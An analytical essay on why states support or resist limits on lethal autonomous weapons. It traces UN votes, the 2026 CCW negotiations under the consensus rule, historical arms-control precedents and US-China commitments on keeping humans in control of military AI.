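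| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

Ukraine abstained only in 2024. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia among the resolution's sponsors. This is probably a cataloguing error, because Russia voted against the resolution and the entry cites different meetings for the sponsors and the vote.

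The resolutions also changed. In 2023 the Assembly asked the UN secretary-general for a report, and in 2024 it approved informal consultations in New York, outside the CCW. Ninety-six states attended them in May 2025. But the 2025 resolution did not provide for further consultations and urged the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

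India's move from no to yes may therefore reflect a change in the resolutions more than a change in India's position. Its main objection in 2023 was that a second forum would duplicate the work of the CCW. By 2025 the General Assembly was sending the subject back to the CCW in Geneva, as India had wanted.

The American change is harder to explain this way. The United States had also objected to work outside the CCW, so the 2025 resolution should have suited it better than the two it had voted for. The new administration seems to have changed the American position on UN oversight of AI in general. On the day of the committee vote, the United States also switched from yes to no on a broader resolution about military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats said the broader resolution might lead to "a global governance regime"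 with central control over a critical technology. They gave this reason only for the broader resolution, but it applies equally well to the one on autonomous weapons.

The United States hardly changed its position on negotiating binding rules, the question that matters most for a treaty. Human Rights Watch reports that the 2024 resolution did not open negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed doing so. The United States voted for the resolution that year, after its diplomats had helped to weaken the text. Its later no vote showed less willingness to take part in UN diplomacy, but it had not supported binding rules before that vote either.

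The timing is also evidence against development as the cause. The United States changed presidents between December 2024 and November 2025, while its technical position changed much less. The Pentagon made its huge budget request for its drone group after the vote.

### How a developer's interest gets into a text

A government can usually protect a weapons programme without saying so, by proposing a definition that leaves out its own weapons, arguing that existing law is enough, or offering voluntary rules.

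China says it supports a ban, but only on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines by five characteristics. Such a weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns from its surroundings in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, very few ever will. Other definitions can be just as narrow. In 2021 France described autonomous weapons as able to change their own programming and set their own objectives, and in 2022 Russia said that they did not yet exist on the battlefield.

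The effect is easiest to see by applying each definition to weapons already in use:

| | US directive | China | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx ship defence gun** | Covered | Not covered: the crew can stop it | Not covered: its goals are fixed | Not covered: it already exists |
| **Harpy anti-radar drone** | Covered | Not covered: it does not learn | Not covered: its goals are fixed | Not covered: it already exists |
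| **Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, if it chose its own target** | Covered | Probably not: nobody could stop it, but nothing suggests that it learned in flight | Probably not, for the same reason | Not covered: it already exists |

A ban that used any of the last three definitions would not cover any of these weapons. The American definition is the broadest, but the Pentagon wrote it to decide which weapons need a senior official's approval, so its breadth only creates some extra paperwork for the United States.

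Hoppenbrouwers (2024) argues in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* that China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons lets it side with smaller countries in public while avoiding a ban that would affect it. That is plausible, since China is developing autonomous vehicles and AI-supported weapons, but the definition could also reflect a belief that only the most extreme weapons need a ban. China accepts the two-tier approach in principle and says that even acceptable weapons must remain under human control. Unlike Russia and the United States, it has also questioned whether existing humanitarian law is adequate.

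Russia bases its position on existing law. Nobody in the talks denies that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Governments disagree about whether it is specific enough about how much control a person must have over these weapons. If it is, each government can keep judging for itself whether its weapons comply. A new treaty would replace some of those judgments with a shared limit.

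Russia has been unusually open about the interest behind this argument. In a 2024 paper described by Jurist, it said that the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also argues that autonomous weapons have benefits and that calls to limit them are premature. Creutz adds that, weapons aside, Russia wants an equal say in such debates and a world with several centres of power, and that a forum where it can block decisions gives it both. This would help explain why Russia opposes even non-binding rules, which would barely restrict its weapons programmes.

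The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, with ten measures that governments promise to follow. Bhatt and Bharadwaj count 54 countries that had endorsed it by March 2024. The declaration assumes that armed forces will use AI and bans nothing. The Pentagon's own rules already required reviews and testing, so signing it did not oblige the United States to give up any weapon.

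American officials gave other reasons in a 2018 paper. They argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. They also warned that a treaty process without the main military powers would create one set of rules for states that have the weapons and another for states that don't. The second argument is hard to dismiss, although the United States would be one of the absent powers.

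Rival governments have split even over voluntary texts. Israel endorsed the American declaration, but China, Iran and Russia did not. China endorsed a call for responsible military AI at a 2023 summit in the Netherlands, but Israel, Iran and Russia did not. Some governments also seem to care about who wrote the text, since promises this mild should have attracted them all if they were worried only about limits on their weapons.

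India would accept a political declaration as a first step. Bhatt and Bharadwaj point to a precedent in space law, where governments agreed on a declaration of principles in 1963 and a treaty four years later. They suggest that India values the CCW because the major military powers take part in it. They also describe India's military interest in autonomous systems, which could watch its remote mountain borders, patrol the Indian Ocean, and keep working where an enemy had cut off communications.

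### Studies of national positions

Few studies have systematically tested why governments take the positions they do. In *Welcoming the "Killer Robot"*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, Harrison Montoya (2024) compared three possible explanations across the United States, Brazil, China, Russia and Egypt: a country's humanitarian beliefs, whether it is a democracy, and whether it could develop autonomous weapons soon. Harrison Montoya found the three explanations equally well supported.

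That result covers only five countries, too few to show which of the three explanations matters most. Democracy looks like the weakest, because the United States and Brazil are both democracies but have ended up on opposite sides, with Brazil leading the call for negotiations in 2025. The ability to develop the weapons correctly separates these two countries, but so would general military power.

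A rough test with more countries gives some support to development as an explanation for governments' positions. Bhatt and Bharadwaj name seven states that are reportedly building autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, Britain and the United States. In the Assembly's 2024 vote, four of the seven opposed the resolution or abstained, compared with 14 of the other 177 states that voted (about 8%). The group that was ready to negotiate had grown to 44 by November 2025, and none of the seven is on the list of its members at the head of Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025).

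This pattern depends on who counts as a developer. Bhatt and Bharadwaj's list leaves out France and Germany, which have large arms industries and signed, and India, which did not sign. The list also cannot show whether states take these positions because they develop the weapons or because they are military powers or American allies. States without a notable programme sometimes vote with the developers. In 2024, Belarus voted against, and Fiji and Nicaragua abstained.

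Hoppenbrouwers offers a different explanation. He compared the statements of countries in the Global South and concluded that their positions depend more on their security situation than on which bloc they belong to. Small states mostly want strict rules soon. Middle powers far from likely battlefields, such as Brazil and Mexico, tend to agree with them, while those close to conflicts want to keep their options open. A Philippine diplomat told him that the Non-Aligned Movement, whose 120 members formally support a treaty, had not been very active in the talks because its members disagreed.

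Hoppenbrouwers's study relies on official statements and one interview, so it can't measure how much geography matters. But unlike a simple division into leaders and followers, it does account for states that have no autonomous weapons but may still oppose a ban because they expect to buy some.

He also predicted that without a treaty soon, more countries would see their rivals acquiring autonomous weapons and start to accept them. Over the next two years, mostly the opposite happened. Abstentions in the Assembly fell from 15 to 7, and more states became ready to negotiate on the rolling text. The milder resolution of 2025 may explain some of the fall in abstentions. Governments may also now support a treaty in Geneva while ordering drones at home.

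### Cases that do not fit

France and Germany are the clearest exceptions among states capable of developing autonomous weapons, which generally resist limits on them. In 2017 they proposed a declaration, and in 2025 they signed a working paper supporting negotiations, although both had been rearming against Russia in the years between. Italy, Spain and Sweden also signed the paper, and by November 2025 it had the support of 17 NATO members in all.

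Reports differ on whether such countries want a treaty, partly because the working paper is easy to misread. Its signatories were ready to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be legally binding. Creutz places France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands in a group that would accept either a treaty or softer rules. France and Germany were ready to negotiate but had not insisted on a treaty. The Netherlands did not sign, but it was chairing the talks and had reason to stay neutral.

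Britain was more cautious. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025) reports that Britain did not join the call to start negotiations in the CCW, though it had often said the CCW was the right place for these discussions. Moyes works for Article 36, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Britain has supported rules drawn from existing humanitarian law, as have Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States. It developed some autonomous weapons early, so its caution fits the theory, but that caution could also reflect a wish to stay close to the United States.

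Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania fit Hoppenbrouwers's explanation better than the one based on early development. All six abstained in 2024 and none signed the 2025 working paper, yet none was an early developer of autonomous weapons. They had a war on or near their own territory and could expect to need any weapon that would offset Russia's larger army. Closeness to Russia doesn't fully explain their positions, though, because Finland and Norway also border it and both signed.

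China's position is the hardest to explain. A state that is behind would normally prefer a ban to racing, unless it expects to take the lead, and China is catching up quickly. Yet it abstains every year, speaks in favour of a treaty when "conditions are mature", and keeps building autonomous weapons. This would fit a state that avoids committing itself because it is unsure whether it will end up ahead or behind, but it would fit equally well if China wanted a good reputation without giving anything up, while Russia and the United States block a treaty.

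Pakistan behaves much more like the follower in the theory. It called for a ban early, signed the 2025 working paper, and stresses the danger to strategic stability as well as to civilians. Hoppenbrouwers notes that Pakistan is also setting aside money for military AI. If there is no treaty, Pakistan intends to match India. India, which is larger and richer, prefers a declaration. Their positions differ roughly as the theory predicts for a leader and a follower, even though neither country pioneered these weapons.

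A new government can also change a country's position. Argentina helped write the 2023 draft protocol and elected a very different president later that year. In 2025, 12 of the 14 governments behind the protocol were on the list of states ready to negotiate, but Argentina was not. The Philippines was also missing, yet it sponsored that year's General Assembly resolution, so absence from the list does not necessarily mean opposition to a treaty.

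Whether a state is developing autonomous weapons is a better guide to whether it resists binding rules than to when it changes its position. The United States changed its vote after an election, India changed its vote after the resolution changed, and France and Germany moved towards negotiations while keeping their arms industries.

### The September 2026 report

The expert group had until the CCW's review conference in November 2026 to finish its draft report. At the end of August, the draft contained 22 paragraphs of "elements" that could go into an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants binding rules, was fairly satisfied. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) said that the elements captured much of the discussion and reflected points on which governments had come closer together.

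The group then spent a week going through the text. Turkey, which had long argued against new law, called the elements a solid basis for future work, according to an automatic transcript on UN Transcripts. On 4 September the members adopted the report by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

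Campaigners were less pleased. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report heavily watered down and says the United States and Russia had chipped away at it. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which advocates a treaty. His judgment is compatible with AFP's, because the report both gave the majority an agreed text to build on and used weaker language to win agreement. No one had promised to turn the text into a treaty, since the group's mandate left the text's legal form open.

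### The November conference

The members met in Geneva on 16 November for a conference that was meant to last five days. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported the proposal, and about a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, which threw the conference into disarray.

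Løvold describes how the central sentence then changed:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; later, an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; later still, an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
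| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The arguments about existing law also influenced the drafts. By Thursday, the agreement's stated purpose was mainly to "clarify" or "codify" the law, with new rules only "where necessary". A treaty written on those terms could have been legally binding and still have added very little to existing law.

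Most of the concessions came before Saturday's last exchange. By 2:00 the majority had given up the word "protocol", and with it any assurance that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text within an hour and a half. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. A negotiator without permission to negotiate can't make concessions, so it can be useful to lack permission, or to claim to. Løvold relies on hallway talk for this part because the decisive meetings were closed.

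"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" in this setting because Russia fought for the change, but the word does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's expert group will have to write its text without knowing whether it will be legally binding. At the end, the group will recommend what form the text should take, and the members will then have to agree on it by consensus.

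The majority kept its 2028 deadline instead of the five years the United States wanted, but Russia and the United States kept the legal status open. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

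### How the consensus rule favours the minority

Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 nations backed the move to regulate autonomous weapons. They would have won a protocol by majority vote, but the number of supporters made little difference under the consensus rule.

Suppose the possible outcomes, from weakest to strongest, are no further talks, talks to "elaborate" an instrument, talks to "negotiate" one, and a binding protocol. Most members prefer a protocol, but one will accept nothing stronger than "elaborate". The others can then choose only between "elaborate" and no further talks, whether 98 members want a protocol or 127 do.

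The majority also needed an agreement more urgently. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, so failure to agree would have ended the talks, and the majority would have lost its only forum that included all the major military powers. Russia and the United States already think existing law is enough, and failure would have left that law unchanged. They had no need to hurry, and the majority made repeated concessions through the night.

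The rule also hides governments' positions. Once Russia objects, a government that quietly agrees can say nothing and avoid the blame. China, India and Israel did not have to block anything on the last night, so the outcome can't show how far each would have gone. The United States and Russia sometimes objected to different things, and the outcome also can't show how much of the final wording was due to each.

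The developers' opposition therefore has more effect in Geneva than in the General Assembly, where the majority decides and they cast only a handful of no votes. In Geneva, one firm objection has always been enough to block agreement, so the developers can force changes to text that every other state is ready to adopt. Deadlock can continue there even if their interest in protecting their weapons has not grown since 2013.

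Supporters of a treaty could get around this by moving to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote and includes countries that never joined the CCW, or by using Article 8 of the CCW itself. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained in an August briefing that the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a state proposes a new protocol in writing and a majority of members, at least 65, agree. Two-thirds of the 98 states counted in November would be enough.

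Neither route would oblige the developers to join. Article 8 lets a majority call the conference but doesn't provide for adopting the protocol by majority, so states could resume the argument over consensus as soon as the conference opens. A treaty from the General Assembly would bind only the states that ratified it. Brazil or Mexico might still value such a treaty as a statement of what is acceptable, but for Pakistan, a treaty without India would leave the main threat in place.

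## When early developers have accepted limits

States that lead in developing a weapon sometimes accept limits on it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, although it had a large programme and no treaty required it to stop. In 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union to give up nationwide missile defences. In 1995 the United States and China both accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind people, although manufacturers in both countries had already built some.

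### Biological weapons

The US Army started its biological weapons programme in 1943. By 1969 it had seven germs and toxins ready for use against people, including anthrax, and a factory in Arkansas to produce them. The Soviet Union had a programme too, but American intelligence knew little about it. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only research on defences. He extended the decision to toxins three months later, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

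Nixon thought he was giving up little by renouncing biological weapons. They take days to make soldiers ill, their effects depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Officials and scientists also worried that other states would copy American work. Few states could afford a nuclear bomb, but many could afford anthrax, and further American research would have shown them how to use it. Fear of being copied often gives a leading developer a reason to continue, but here it was a reason to stop, because the United States had more to lose if everyone had the weapon than it could gain by having it first.

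Public opinion also favoured limits. Many Americans were angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died near a nerve gas testing ground in Utah in 1968. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons as an option, and tests over the Pacific had suggested that the weapons could infect people across large areas. The judgement that they had little military value was therefore partly political.

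Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, make or stockpile these weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then secretly expanded their programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

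Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. If Soviet leaders didn't believe it either, inspections of American laboratories might have removed one of their motives for continuing the Soviet program. Inspections would have mattered less if they wanted to be the only side with biological weapons, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

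A state that gives up a weapon because the weapon is of little use to it can keep its promise without trusting its rival. The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme even after defectors revealed the Soviet one. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system, partly because inspectors might expose defence research and company secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

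### Missile defence

It is harder to say who was ahead in missile defence. The Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s. The United States had not deployed any, but it had better radars and computers. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the planned American system, Safeguard.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each, with up to 100 interceptors per area. Two years later they reduced this to one area each. Both had reason to doubt that larger defences were worth the money, because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. They also had reason to fear each other's defences, since a state that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Soviet leaders had initially described missile defence as harmless, but they became more interested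 in limits once the United States planned a system of its own.

Each side could check on the other, because missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites. In 1983 the United States spotted an illegal radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear down the radar, which had never operated.

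The United States opened its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975, but the House of Representatives voted to close it a day after it became fully operational. American interest in missile defence revived in the 1980s, and in June 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty, citing the threat of missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran. By then Russia was too poor to compete, and a defence against a few missiles looked more practical than one against thousands. The treaty had lasted 30 years, and the United States left when it was well ahead and had found a new use for the weapon. The withdrawal may, however, have encouraged Russia to build its nuclear torpedo.

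### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage sensors and eyes. In 1995 a Chinese state company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could injure eyes from two or three kilometres away. The Pentagon at first opposed a ban, fearing it would restrict useful lasers such as range finders. It changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser soon after. In October CCW members adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers, under the same consensus rule that has since held up the talks on autonomous weapons.

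The Pentagon had good reason to worry about other countries' lasers because American pilots and gunners depended on their eyesight. A cheap laser could end a pilot's career and perhaps bring down the aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Sweden had also campaigned for a ban, and no government wanted to defend blinding people to the public. Armies had plenty of other ways to disable enemy soldiers, so they gave up little by accepting a ban.

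They gave up even less because the ban is narrow. It applies only to lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers that dazzle, guide bombs or destroy sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Nobody inspects for violations, but there is no clear case of a state using a banned laser in war since then. China's proposed ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons is similarly narrow and might be just as easy to comply with.

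### Which conditions hold for autonomous weapons

| | Biological weapons | Missile defence | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low military value?** | Yes, in Nixon's view | Yes, for the cost | Yes | No, for most types |
| **Rough parity?** | Unclear; the Soviet programme was secret | Yes, until the 1990s | Probably | Varies by type |
| **Verification?** | No | Yes, by satellite | No | Difficult |
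| **Fear of others having it?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Did the limit last?** | American restraint did; the Soviet Union cheated | For 30 years | Yes, so far | – |

In all three cases, leaders accepted limits on a weapon when they expected little from it and feared what others would do with it. For autonomous weapons, only the fear is clearly present, and fear alone can just as easily persuade a state to build them, especially after the war in Ukraine has shown how useful drones can be. Verification made the limits on missile defence easier to enforce, but the other two agreements were reached without it.

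One weakness of this comparison is that governments may call a weapon useless because they have already decided to give it up. It also includes only cases in which leaders agreed to limits, so it can't show how often they refused to limit weapons of equally low value. The American withdrawal in 2002 is better evidence, because the treaty stayed the same while the expected value of missile defence rose.

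Military value also differs between types of autonomous weapon. A navy would find it very hard to give up automatic guns that stop missiles, but it might lose little by giving up a weapon that is too unreliable to use in battle or that could start a nuclear war by mistake. Early developers are most likely to support limits on weapons of the second kind, although such limits would not restrict most of the competition.

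### Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

The leader could also keep the weapon and compensate the follower for not building it. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the leader gives the follower other technology in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they don't divert material to weapons.

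Two states are developing a technology, and one has made more discoveries than the other. In each round, each state decides whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. An ordinary discovery benefits a state in every later round, and benefits it more if its rival lacks the discovery. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains in every later round, while the loser suffers.

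Under the bargain, the follower stops its research and gives up the chance of a breakthrough. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing.

In one example, research costs 1 per round and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per round to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. One new discovery in ten is the breakthrough, which brings the winner 1 per round and costs the loser 4. A state's research also causes accidents that cost each side 0.25 per round on average. These numbers determine the follower's chance of winning if both states race:

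| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Would the follower accept the bargain? | Would the leader keep sharing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes | Bargain |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Yes | No | Race |

When the gap is small, the follower's chance of winning is too good to give up. A leader that is far ahead has little fear of losing, so it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. The follower still races in that case because ordinary discoveries are worth having even if it never reaches the breakthrough.

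Higher stakes can make the bargain possible. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the follower accepts at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it has less to fear from a race. The bargain also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without an offer from the leader. If they are worth too much, no gap allows a bargain.

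The leader could offer money instead, but the gap would grow as the leader made new discoveries. Eventually the follower would be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresees this may refuse the money. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can sometimes work even if the leader can't detect secret research, because a follower that cheats has to pay for its research and risks an accident that would expose the cheating.

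One historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that states without nuclear weapons should not get them. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The final treaty included a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers had reason to offer this because several objectors could have built a bomb within about a decade. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, out of roughly 40 that could build them.

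The example is open to dispute. Some historians deny that the United States saw the treaty as a trade. The United States also shared nuclear technology with countries that had not joined. American security guarantees gave many allies another reason not to build a bomb. Some studies have found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

A similar bargain over autonomous weapons would have the added problem that civilian and military software are hard to separate. A program that helps a delivery drone avoid obstacles can help an attack drone do the same. For most types of weapon, the gap between the leader and its followers may also be too small or too large for a bargain. With cheap drones, followers are often close enough to expect to catch up, while with autonomous combat jets, the leader may be too far ahead to think it needs a deal.

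American policy is currently to withhold technology from China rather than share it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

### What leading states have accepted on military AI

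The early developers have made several promises to keep people in control of military AI. Almost all are voluntary, and they are most specific about nuclear weapons, whose use few leaders would want to leave to a machine.

The American political declaration of 2023, which China and Russia have not endorsed, is the broadest written text. In its first version, published that February, the United States called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it dropped this provision from the version that other countries endorsed in November.

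In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people must keep control of any decision to launch a nuclear attack, and both governments included this commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements from Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. But the nuclear powers have not agreed on what human control means or how to check it, and the Arms Control Association found that they were not actively discussing how to enforce it.

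The record of the 2026 talks between Xi and President Donald Trump is less clear:

| Date | Commitment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Written Chinese list of results |
| September 2026 | An agreement between the two militaries on crisis communication, to be concluded "as soon as possible" | Same list |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |
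| November 2026 | AI in general to remain under human control | Written Chinese account of what Xi said |

The September commitments in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) could help in a crisis, but they don't limit any weapon.

Bessent described the November agreement in a CNBC interview the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but later said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker because it requires a human only at the launch. A general could meet that requirement by ordering a thousand drones into battle, even if the drones then chose every target themselves. The second version would therefore allow every autonomous weapon now in use.

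China's written account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders may have agreed on a principle, but there is no public text that either could accuse the other of breaking.

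The nuclear powers are reluctant to let others define their promises, as a UN General Assembly vote in late 2025 shows. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China, voted against the resolution, though each of the four has promised to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons.

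The votes don't necessarily contradict the promises. A government can insist that a person decides whether to launch a missile while using AI to sort warnings or route messages, and the resolution covered those systems too. The United States may also have been objecting to UN involvement in general, as with its other votes that year. Russia also objects to shared definitions. In a 2024 comment to the UN, it called human control an important constraint but did not want phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they lack a clear legal meaning.

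A state might abandon even a sincere promise if the balance of power changes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep its nuclear weapons under human control. They cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system and suggest that such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack has more use for automatic retaliation than one confident that its forces would survive.

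### Treaties without the main developers

Since the early developers have accepted so little, supporters of a treaty could proceed without them. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recommends this, using the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as models. Supporters of these bans left forums that required consensus and negotiated under rules that allowed a vote. They finished each treaty in 7 to 15 months.

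Human Rights Watch argues that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon, which can influence even countries that never join. Companies may stop making the weapon, or those countries' allies may refuse to allow it on their territory. The absence of the main powers can even help the negotiators, since nobody taking part has an interest in weakening the text. Some producers may also take part. About two-thirds of the countries that had made or used cluster munitions joined the talks on banning them.

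American officials made the opposite argument in 2018, saying that such a treaty restrains only states that were not the problem. The nuclear ban supports their view, since none of the 74 states that had joined it by October 2025 had nuclear weapons. A ban could also leave its members worse off if an enemy that had not joined kept the weapon.

Landmines are a better test, because many countries that joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty had the weapon. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, compared with 126 for the CCW, whose rules on mines are weaker. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

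American behaviour is weak evidence for the argument about stigma. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped making them in the 1990s. But it had banned exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, and it then fought mostly in wars where it had little need for mines. When mines became useful again, the stigma was not enough to prevent their use. Russia laid huge numbers of them in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty.

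In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while Russia kept it. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not let a country complete its withdrawal during a war.

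These withdrawals are strong evidence that a ban is hard to maintain next to a powerful enemy that ignores it, but weaker evidence that the ban has failed everywhere. About 160 countries are still members. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 159 to 1 to promote the treaty, with Russia opposed and 19 countries abstaining, according to the United Nations. The reasons for joining have hardly changed for countries far from any likely invasion.

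A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to reach than the mine ban. Mines had killed and injured civilians for decades before governments banned them, so campaigners could point to thousands of victims. Mines were also an old technology that many armies thought they could do without. Autonomous weapons have caused few confirmed deaths so far, and armies expect them to become more useful.

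The five countries that left the mine ban might also be the first to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Four of them had already abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote on these weapons. The fifth, Finland, signed the 2025 call to start negotiations.
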